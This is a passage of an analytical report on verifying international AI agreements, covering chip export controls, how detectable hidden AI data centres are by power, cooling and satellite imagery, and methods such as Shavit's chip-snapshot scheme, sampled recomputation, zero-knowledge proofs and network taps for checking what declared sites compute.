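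The concentration of the chip industry, however, favours cooperation on export controls. Lind and Mastanduno accept this but say CoCom had the same advantage, because the United States and its allies also dominated advanced technology then. Production is more concentrated now than it was under CoCom. In the 1970s the Soviet Union could ask American, British, French or Japanese companies for a large computer. Today most advanced AI chips, including the H200, come from TSMC, which relies on ASML's machines. An agreement among a handful of governments could therefore restrict chip production in a way that CoCom never could for computers.

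This advantage may not last. Lind and Mastanduno describe how the Chinese chipmaker SMIC used older lithography machines to make advanced chips for Huawei, though a far larger share of them were faulty than at TSMC. The Townhall column claims that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. It gives no source, and shipment numbers don't measure how powerful the chips are.

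Concentration in the chip supply chain makes it much easier to deny China the means to manufacture leading chips, and a government could ask TSMC and Nvidia for a reliable count of those they produce. After the first sale, however, the chips belong to thousands of companies in dozens of countries, and a monopoly in Taiwan does not help an official in Washington find out whether a server in Malaysia has been resold or who is renting it.

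## Whether a large AI data centre can be hidden

Chips that disappear from the sales records still use electricity and give off heat wherever they run. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) agrees with Sastry and colleagues that this makes large-scale AI development easier to monitor than data or algorithms. How much easier depends mainly on how much electricity a training run needs, which anyone can estimate from published figures.

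### The power needed for one training run

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times the estimate for GPT-4, would need about 32,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed. That peak is roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so each chip would perform about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP over the 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Sastry and colleagues assume 30%, which would raise the number of chips to 43,000.

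Their figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s works out at 1.25 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the organisation estimates the size of data centres, adds 14% for other computing equipment, bringing the total to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, or 45 megawatts for the run. Cooling and other overheads add 20–40% at peak, so the whole site would need 54 to 63 megawatts. At Epoch AI's average cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, the site would cost about $1.7 billion to build and equip.

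A site built in 2026 could be much smaller. Epoch AI believes that most leading developers now train in 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit. Newer chips also do more work per watt. Many data centres in 2026 were using Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia rates one of these chips, the B200, at about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and up to 1.2 kilowatts. With Epoch AI's allowance for servers and other equipment, each B200 needs about 2.1 kilowatts.

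| Chip and arithmetic | Chips needed for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 16,000 | 23 MW |
| B200, 8-bit | 6,400 | 13 MW |

The 8-bit rows are probably optimistic, because engineers would still have to achieve 40% of a much higher peak. But an operator could use fewer chips and wait longer. About 1,600 B200s could finish the same run in a year on 3.3 megawatts.

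### Comparison with a centrifuge plant

A secret plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year needs far less power than a large AI data centre. The IAEA's significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. By the standard formula, producing that quantity at 90% enrichment from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units, if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. The World Nuclear Association gives 40–50 kilowatt-hours per unit for modern centrifuges. At 50, the plant would use about 270,000 kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 31 kilowatts, about as much as a dozen electric heaters.

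The AI site in the H100 example needs roughly 1,500 times as much power as the centrifuge plant, and the B200 site needs more than 400 times as much. Older centrifuges are less efficient, but even a plant that used ten times as much electricity per unit would need only about 300 kilowatts. Iraq's calutrons used far more, and the huge electricity supply at Tarmiya helped to reveal them.

By this calculation, an AI facility large enough for a leading training run is much easier to find than a centrifuge plant, which contradicts the general claim that AI is harder to find than nuclear technology. Power use is only one clue, however, and a centrifuge plant may also leave enriched particles that inspectors can collect.

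### Signs of a large site

Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. If evaporating water carried away all 45 megawatts, the site would need about 1,600 tonnes of water a day. Building underground hides the halls, but the site still has to release the heat.

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units, usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, stand around the buildings or on their roofs. Backup diesel generators stand in rows beside the buildings. A substation, usually nearby, connects the site to the grid. In China a building often covers the substation, but analysts can still see the cables coming out.

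Construction can also reveal a large data centre. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, which is very fast for a building project but leaves plenty of time to photograph the cleared ground and unfinished roofs.

A government could look for other signs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests infrared images, customs records of key components, and electricity data, which spies might have to obtain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day because its chips run constantly. It also says that intelligence agencies already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction.

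Large projects also need many people. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 credits more than 280, not counting Microsoft's staff, and builders and suppliers would know about the site too. Any of them might reveal the project, though automation could reduce the number of people it needs.

These signs are better at revealing a data centre than at showing that it is used for AI. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, and may struggle even to distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. Epoch AI is more confident that modern AI sites can be identified, because of their heavy cooling. The two views are easier to reconcile for the largest sites, since the cooling at smaller ones looks more ordinary.

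### How Epoch AI finds and measures data centres

Epoch AI usually finds data centres by starting with a lead, such as a company announcement, a news report or a social media post, and then searching satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts found a large patch of cleared land there with buildings that resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for a Meta one in Ohio.

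They estimate a site's size mainly from its cooling equipment. Using specifications for hundreds of products, they worked out how a unit's cooling capacity depends on its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. They multiply the capacity of one unit by the number of units, then adjust for heat that does not come from computing equipment.

A count at one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, found seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, close to the roughly 212 megawatts implied by the water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that in September 2026 the whole site had 237 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 199,000 H100s.

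Epoch AI estimates that its figure for the power of a site's computing equipment is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six methods gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. Analysts first put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They realised that this was too much for a building of that size, but a verifier might not notice a less extreme mistake.

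By 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30–78%. Earlier in the year, Koopmanschap and Barten cited a figure of 15% of frontier chips. The two measures differ slightly, but coverage has clearly grown. Most of the missing capacity is probably not hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, mainly in the United States, that opened in 2024 or later.

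But its success is weak evidence that the method would work against a government that wanted to hide a site, because Epoch AI relies heavily on owners who announce their projects and file for permits. It acknowledges that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. Some standard Amazon buildings can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, although Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat.

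Commercial satellites had also photographed Fordow before most outsiders knew to look there. An intelligence agency has better sensors than Epoch AI and can search more widely, but it still needs to know where to look. Nor can it easily copy Epoch AI's full method. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI does not explain in detail how it interprets the images, while the research company SemiAnalysis sells its model rather than publishing it.

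### Why smaller sites are harder to find

The evidence that satellites can find sites above 10 megawatts comes largely from one test. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer in 2025, that identifies data centres in images. It recognised every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The sample is too small to show exactly where detection fails, and the test did not include any owner trying to hide a site.

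Cooling equipment is also likely to make a data centre of about that size harder to hide. Cooling towers and large water-cooled plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt AI site can fit into 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small rarely need such equipment. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside a small building therefore gives an analyst good reason to look more closely.

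At 1 megawatt, a data centre can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 kilowatts, it fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Low-flying aircraft would get sharper pictures than satellites, but only of the same ordinary equipment. A government can also refuse to let them into its airspace.

Electricity records have a similar problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably leaves out many in China. Inspectors could plausibly check a list of that length. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other commercial customers use about as much electricity as the smallest of these.

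A large AI data centre can also be hard to distinguish from other large users of electricity. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Many use as much power as the AI site in the H100 example, and smelters and paper mills also draw heavily on the grid around the clock. Inspectors might find a site through its electricity bill, but they could not tell from the bill that it contained AI chips.

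### Estimates of how much could stay hidden

The most specific published estimates are of how much of the world's compute a government could hide, not how likely a particular building is to be found. They come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the scenario, the group thinks the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. They would find most in huge data centres and trace the rest through the manufacturers' customer records.

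According to the underlying estimate, quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, if China competently diverted chips starting a year before the agreement, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group gives this range an 80% probability and assumes that American officials are also competent.

Of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted, even 0.1% would be about 20,000, and 1.4% would be about 280,000. The H100 example uses only 32,000, less than a quarter of the median estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024. Koopmanschap and Barten think that on the order of a million chips may remain unaccounted for after further tracing, which gives a much looser, rough upper bound on the size of the largest secret cluster.

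A government that has diverted chips still has to power them. The same discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a future secret project, before allowing for the chance that someone detects it. That much compute would need more than 650 megawatts at the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028. A site that size would be very hard to hide from satellites, even if the chips were missing from the accounts.

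The 98.5% estimate also depends on things that do not exist yet. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the scenario, say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that owners could declare. Epoch AI's database cannot confirm this, because it covers less than half of world capacity and leaves out many smaller sites. Manufacturers' records, including Huawei's, would help a great deal, but only if both governments could inspect and trust them. The estimate seems plausible for a well-run agreement, but it does not describe what anyone could verify in 2026.

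The importance of the missing 1.5% depends on what a secret project could do with it. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's view that such a project would need more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage, partly because the agreement would also slow research into better algorithms. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says it would rather let permitted projects grow through more compute than through better algorithms, because a secret project can copy algorithms but not chips. That would limit what the secret project could copy, but one reader asks what would stop it from rediscovering forbidden algorithms on its own.

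### Less compute for the same ability

As researchers find better ways to train models, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months.

If better algorithms cut computing requirements threefold a year, the site in the H100 example would shrink in two years from 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts to about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts. It would still need 14 megawatts at the slow end of the interval, but only 1.6 at the fast end. The site could therefore end up above or below the 10-megawatt line depending only on how fast algorithms improve.

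Progress may also be slower for a small, secret project than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past improvement came from methods whose advantage grows with the amount of compute, so someone training a modest model would have gained much less from them. Hidden clusters therefore do not necessarily become three times more useful each year.

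Better chips also reduce the power needed for a given amount of computing. Epoch AI expects Google's Omaha site to have the equivalent of 904,000 H100s by the third quarter of 2028, running on 395 megawatts. The power needed for the equivalent of one H100 would fall from 1.2 to 0.44 kilowatts. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic would then need about 7 megawatts, even without better algorithms.

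This affects where an agreement can usefully set its limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which would ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute. Their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The 90-day calculation gives these sizes:

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s, 16-bit | B200s, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 chips, 0.45 MW | 64 chips, 0.13 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 chips, 4.5 MW | 640 chips, 1.3 MW |
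| 10²⁶ | 32,000 chips, 45 MW | 6,400 chips, 13 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 chips, 450 MW | 64,000 chips, 134 MW |

A satellite could probably find a site big enough to break the highest limit in 90 days, but not one that broke the lowest. The draft treaty that proposes 10²⁴ FLOP would also ban runs above 10²³ FLOP that train an existing model further. At this scale, AI is as hard to find as people often claim. On H100s, such a run needs 32 chips and 45 kilowatts, not much more power than the uranium plant, and on B200s it needs less than half the plant's power.

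A fixed compute limit covers less and less of what governments were worried about. If a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold a year, it will take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP after four years. Governments could lower the limit to match, but they would then have to look for sites that need only about half a megawatt, even with today's H100s.

The most advanced projects, by contrast, have grown. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010, and projects that the leading machine of 2030 would need two million chips and 9 gigawatts. A secret developer can therefore reach an old level of ability with a smaller site each year, but would need a larger one each year to keep up with the leaders. Whether the smaller site is dangerous depends on whether the harm comes from reaching a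 certain ability or from being ahead of everyone else.

### Training across several sites

Developers can also divide one training run among several sites. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes part of the data, and all the groups combine their updates to the model before the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters, a 16-bit update for every parameter amounts to 2 terabytes. If each step takes 20 seconds, a site would have to send about 100 gigabytes per second, which is why developers normally put the chips close together.

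Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method lets each site take hundreds of training steps on its own before sharing its changes. If the sites in the example exchanged updates every 500 steps, which would take just under three hours, the average data rate would fall to 200 megabytes per second, which a commercial fibre connection can carry. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends parts of the model in turn, compresses them, and lets the chips keep working while the data travels.

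Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, worries that such methods could let distant computers train a model together without being detected by systems designed to monitor large sites. The DeepMind researchers he quotes were more cautious, saying they still had to study how to tune the method for larger models and more sites.

By 2026, public projects had trained models over the internet, but not at the scale of the leading models. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using chips on three continents. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. In early 2026 another project, Covenant-72B, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or eight times as much computation. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 200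 times as much as Covenant-72B.

A well-funded government would not have to connect its data centres over the public internet. Google's technical report on Gemini describes training its largest version in 2023 across several data centres joined by the company's own fast network. The fact that no larger training run over the internet is publicly known is therefore weak evidence that a state could not carry out a larger run across several sites, although it would also have to hide any dedicated cables between secret sites.

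Distributing training across sites also has drawbacks. Prime Intellect's chips spent between 83% and 96% of the time computing, depending on how far apart they were. Infrequent updates can also make training less efficient, especially with many sites. In DiLoCo's basic form, every site needs enough memory for the whole model. Each parameter typically needs about 16 bytes during training, so a trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes, or at least 200 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Such a site would use at least 0.3 megawatts and could still fit in an ordinary commercial building.

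If a government divided the 32,000 H100s among 45 sites of about 1 megawatt each, no single site would look unusual from above, particularly if it were part of an existing data centre. But each would have its own deliveries, staff and network traffic. If inspectors had an independent 5% chance of discovering each site, they would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. More sites would therefore make detection more likely, whereas the 1975 task force on Intourist's computers worried that more sites would give someone more chances to cheat unnoticed. Finding one site would not necessarily lead inspectors to the rest, though, and finding 700 chips would not prove that anyone had trained a forbidden model.

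Distributed training also makes it harder to define a single site. Epoch AI's *Data centers* usually groups buildings less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them. That is sensible for a map, but a treaty with the same rule would give developers a reason to put buildings slightly farther apart so that they counted as separate sites.

### How the line moves

The answer to whether a data centre can be hidden therefore depends mainly on its size, but also on how much its owner is willing to spend on hiding it. These judgments use the B200 figures for 90 days of training:

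- *Above 100 megawatts*: a government would find it very hard to conceal the construction and cooling for long, although it might pass the site off as an ordinary data centre or cryptocurrency mine. Such a site could perform more than 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
- *From 10 to 100 megawatts*: satellites will probably find a site that its owner has not tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can rule out a deliberately hidden site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, but consider the top of that range difficult to conceal. At 10 megawatts, a site could perform about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the estimate for GPT-4.
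- *From 1 to 10 megawatts*: an observer would usually need a tip, purchase records or electricity data to know which building to examine. A site of about 3 megawatts could match the estimate for GPT-4 in 90 days, and a smaller one could do so if its operators were patient or linked it to others.
- *Below 1 megawatt*: satellites are of little use. These sites could run finished models, train existing ones further or take part in a distributed run.

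In 2026 the 10-megawatt detection threshold is a little below the power needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP on B200s. Better sensors or well-placed informants could lower the threshold, but more efficient chips and algorithms are shrinking the sites that inspectors need to find. A reliable count of new chips would help more than better images. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before the agreement. The hidden stock would then stop growing and gradually wear out, though better algorithms could still make it more useful.

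A government with a large declared data centre might not need a hidden one. If its chips ran at 40% of peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, Google's Omaha site could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a week. Its cooling towers would look the same from above whatever the chips were computing.

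## Verifying what a known data centre computes

An inspector inside Google's Omaha site could count the servers and record their serial numbers, but could not see what the chips were computing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that a person in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its calculations without special tools. Western engineers had the same problem in Soviet computer rooms in the 1970s.

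### One building, many uses

An operator who wants to make weapons-grade uranium in a plant meant for reactor fuel has to run the centrifuges for longer or connect them differently. The operator of a data centre only has to load different software to switch from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model. Inspectors can collect particles of enriched uranium, but no comparable trace of the training remains once new data overwrites the old in the chips' memory.

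Even two training runs can look alike. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that a model built to benefit society and one built for crime need the same hardware and may differ only in their code and data. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.)

Measurements of power consumption, network traffic and chip activity can distinguish some kinds of computing work. Training keeps chips busy for weeks and makes them exchange data constantly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that used these measurements to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. At that rate, an inspector would misjudge about 50 jobs in every 1,000. The data also came from cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tested the method on an operator who was disguising the work. The method also can't distinguish permitted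 training from forbidden training. For example, a power meter can't show whether an operator has broken a rule against training on code for cyberattacks, because it doesn't measure what the data contains.

The finished model can also leave the site quickly. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes, which a single 100-gigabit connection, a common size at the edge of a data centre, can transfer in under three minutes. Closing the site afterwards would prevent more training there but would not recover the copies. Shavit treats the spread of illegally trained models as a separate problem.

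### Shavit's scheme

Many later proposals draw on Shavit's. It relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from a file. If anyone changes the file, its hash no longer matches, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. An operator can therefore give inspectors the hash of a secret record today and prove later that it has not altered the record. The scheme has five steps:

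1. *List the chips.* Governments follow each new chip from the factory and enter its owner in a directory, which they update when someone resells or scraps it.
2. *Declare the work.* For every training run, the operator keeps a transcript containing the data in the order used, the settings, and copies of the weights saved along the way. Inspectors receive only hashes of it.
3. *Record snapshots.* At random moments, on average once every ten days, each chip's built-in software briefly stops the chip, copies the part of the model in its memory and stores a hash of the copy.
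4. *Inspect some chips.* Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. An operator who does not want inspectors in the building can send the servers to a neutral site.
5. *Recompute part of the run.* The operator has to produce a transcript that leads to the recorded snapshot. Inspectors rerun pieces of it on a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust, and check there whether the run followed the rules.

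The snapshots have to come at random moments because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. One chip holds only a fragment of a large model, but that fragment contains millions of numbers, so it is extremely unlikely to come from any other run. The inspectors learn whether the transcript passed but do not see the data or the weights.

They need to find only one chip from each forbidden run, so the largest runs take the fewest inspections to catch. Shavit calculated how many chips they would have to inspect each year for a 90% chance of detecting a run within 30 days of its end, assuming chips as fast as an H100:

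| Size of run (FLOP) | One operator with 100,000 chips | 10 million chips worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

Faster chips make inspection harder, because a run of a given size needs fewer of them. Assuming chips three times as fast, Shavit estimated that policing runs of 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Epoch AI has since counted 20.2 million chips, more than Shavit assumed. With that number, the same calculation gives about 470 inspectors, or fewer than 50 if they looked only for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Staffing would not be the main obstacle in either case.

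The timing is more worrying, because detecting a run thirty days after it ends is late when someone can copy the trained model in minutes. The calculation also covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit, because a snapshot from early in a run does not show that the run later exceeded the limit. Shavit suggests that inspectors could catch a run before it finishes by setting a lower limit and inspecting chips continuously, which would require more inspections.

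Shavit's scheme would also exempt some chips. Many older chips lack the security features it needs. Newer ones may be doing climate modelling or other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip's built-in software to tell this from AI training. He hoped governments would press operators to enrol more chips over time. Until then, the scheme would show only that the chips an operator had agreed to enrol had not taken part in a forbidden run.

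### Recomputing a random sample

Inspectors cannot rerun everything a large data centre does, because they would need another data centre of the same size. Sampling makes the task manageable. Suppose an operator divides a year's declared work into equal segments and 1% of the records are false, because the chips were really doing something else. A randomly chosen record has a 99% chance of being genuine. The chance that all of 300 such records are genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so inspectors who recompute 300 segments will probably find at least one false record:

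*Chance of detection = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%*

The chance of detection depends heavily on the share of false records but hardly at all on the total number of segments, provided that total is much larger than 300. If 0.1% of the records were false instead of 1%, the same 300 samples would detect the cheating only 26% of the time. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, uses the same formula to show that 3,200 samples would raise this to 96%.

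For the largest sites, a 1% margin is too large. At the speed assumed earlier, 1% of a year's work at Omaha would be about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two and a half times the estimate for GPT-4. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be only 0.02% of the year's work, and inspectors would need about 15,000 samples for a 95% chance of detecting it. American officials had the same problem with the Cyber 76 in 1976.

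Recomputation also takes more computing than the small number of samples suggests. A year contains about 100,000 five-minute segments. Recomputing 300 of them from Omaha would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s about seven months. Using 30-second segments would reduce this to three weeks, but the operator would then have to save its model about a million times a year, since it could not know which starting points the inspectors would want. If it was training a trillion-parameter model, each copy would be about 16 terabytes. Shavit thinks operators would accept a 1% increase in their computing costs much more readily than a 20% increase, so researchers have good reason to look for cheaper checks.

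The sampling formula applies only if the records are complete. Inspectors draw their sample from the operator's own list, so no amount of sampling will reveal a secret job that the operator has left off it.

The operator must also be unable to predict which segments the inspectors will check. It has to hand over hashes of all its records before they choose, or it could go back and do the declared work for the chosen segments alone. An operator that did all the declared work would pass every check, but it could train in secret only if it had spare capacity. Inspectors therefore also need to know how much computing the chips could have done.

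### When the same calculation gives different answers

Recomputation has to produce the same answer as the original work, and this is difficult on AI chips. A chip rounds its result after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles at once. Shavit expected two repetitions of a training run to diverge gradually, and would have accepted an approximate match.

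Accepting approximate matches gives an operator some room to cheat, but requiring strict ones can lead the verifier to accuse an honest operator. If 0.1% of honest segments failed the test, a sample of 300 would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time. The IAEA had to make a similar choice when it set alarm levels for plutonium plants.

The problem now looks largely solvable for inference. Cankaya ran models repeatedly on Nvidia chips with ordinary software and got results identical to the last bit, as long as certain conditions stayed the same. An inspector would need to know these conditions: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator had divided the model among chips, and the size of each batch of requests. Results did not match for a few models stored in compressed number formats, because their software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

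Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips, including the A100 and H100, so that inspectors could check results on ordinary processors. In one test on part of a small language model, all 71 million intermediate values matched. He estimates that checking 3,200 samples a day from a much larger model would take about three server processors, or at least 30 with the extra computation needed to imitate the chips.

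Exact matching can also expose some hidden work. If an operator adds a secret request to a batch, the larger batch often changes the last digits of the reported results. But some newer software gives the same results at any batch size, so inspectors might have to insist on software whose results change with batch size.

Training is harder to verify, and Cankaya did not test whether an inspector could replay a rival's training run. The calculations that adjust a model's weights often add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, which can change the result. Repeatable methods exist, and he cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that leading developers already prefer them.

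Much of the research on replaying training builds on Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 method. The developer saves copies of the model during training, and a checker replays some of the intervals between them, starting with those where the weights changed most. Shavit reports that other researchers later forged records that passed the original test. To make forgery harder, he suggests that operators commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they cannot yet know what the saved copies will contain. It is unclear how this would work for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates training data through its own attempts during training. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

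Researchers have applied replay to commercial training services. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a system that replays selected parts of a fine-tuning job, in which a contractor trains an existing model further for a customer. *OVIG* (2026) proposes a similar check but does not cover attacks on the optimizer's state, the working values that a training algorithm carries from one step to the next. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes that the contractor produce a record built from hashes. Anyone could check this record with little computation, but they would need the model's complete starting state.

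These methods are better suited to a customer checking whether a contractor did the training it ordered than to an arms inspector, who wants to know whether the operator did anything else.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof would let an operator show mathematically that it had done a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the model weights. Inspectors would learn only whether the claim was true, and would not have to repeat the calculation. In principle, this is the best way to catch cheats while protecting secrets.

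These proofs are still far too slow for training. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), an earlier method called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition model much smaller than today's leading models. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years. zkLLMPoT makes the proof practical by showing only that a saved model has certain properties, without following each training step, so the proof does not grow with the length of the run. This could show that a declared model had met a required standard, but not how much compute the operator had used to train it.

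Better hardware may reduce the overhead of proving. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) looks for savings in the regular structure of AI work. For example, a model's weights stay the same from one customer's request to the next, so some of the proving work could be reused. This saving isn't available when a developer trains a whole model, because the weights change at every step.

Even a fast proof would cover only the calculation the operator chose to prove, so an operator could prove every declared job and still run an undeclared one.

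### Looking for unreported work

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device that would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and send inspectors only hashes of the traffic. A splitter on the optical fibre would give the operator a copy of everything the inspectors received, so the operator could confirm that no secrets were leaving with the hashes. If the inspectors later challenged a hash, the operator would have to submit the original data to a secure facility for checking.

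This could make it much harder to get the results of secret work out of the data centre, which would help with the problem of copied weights, but it would not stop the chips from doing that work. The researchers estimate that some information could still leak through a model's ordinary answers. Guards would also have to make sure the monitored cables were the only way out, since someone could carry a model out on a storage drive.

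The researchers have not built the device. Their simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical connection carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. They point to commercial equipment that already works at such speeds and think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. That seems plausible, but a device that rival governments could rely on would also need hostile testing by outside experts.

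Inspectors could also compare the work an operator declared with the amount its chips could have done. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call this compute accounting. It resembles the accounts for a uranium plant:

*Unaccounted compute = estimated work done − declared work*

The estimate depends on how efficiently the chips ran. Suppose Omaha's chips ran at 40% of peak speed but Google claimed 36%. Google could then hide a tenth of the site's work, or about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. Inspectors would need to know how efficiently each declared job should have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

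Power meters would help inspectors because busy chips use more electricity than idle ones, and the readings would reveal little of the operator's confidential information beyond how busy the site was. But Ansari found no published study of how often power measurements would misidentify other work as AI training. Until someone measures this, inspectors will not know how much unexplained electricity use is cause for concern.

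### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues do not expect any single method to be flawless. They propose six layers, each of which could eventually provide a separate check on the use of thousands of AI chips over several months:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and owners may have to replace older chips |
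| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters estimate total activity, and trusted chips recompute samples | The analysis is unfinished and probably needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Accomplices may be few or loyal |
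| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries find it hard to check the evidence |

Whistleblowers, interviews and spies could be available soonest, and could also provide evidence of hidden sites, which a device inside a declared data centre cannot do. The technical layers would reveal less to inspectors about the operator's business, but Baker and colleagues think operators will probably be able to get round them until researchers make substantial progress. Their paper draws on 18 interviews with experts and is a working draft that has not been formally peer reviewed.

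If six layers failed independently and each had a 30% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it less than once in a thousand times. In practice, some would probably fail together. Network taps and analog sensors both rely on trusted clusters to analyse their data, so a flaw in those clusters could weaken both. A government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

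### Existing hardware or new chips

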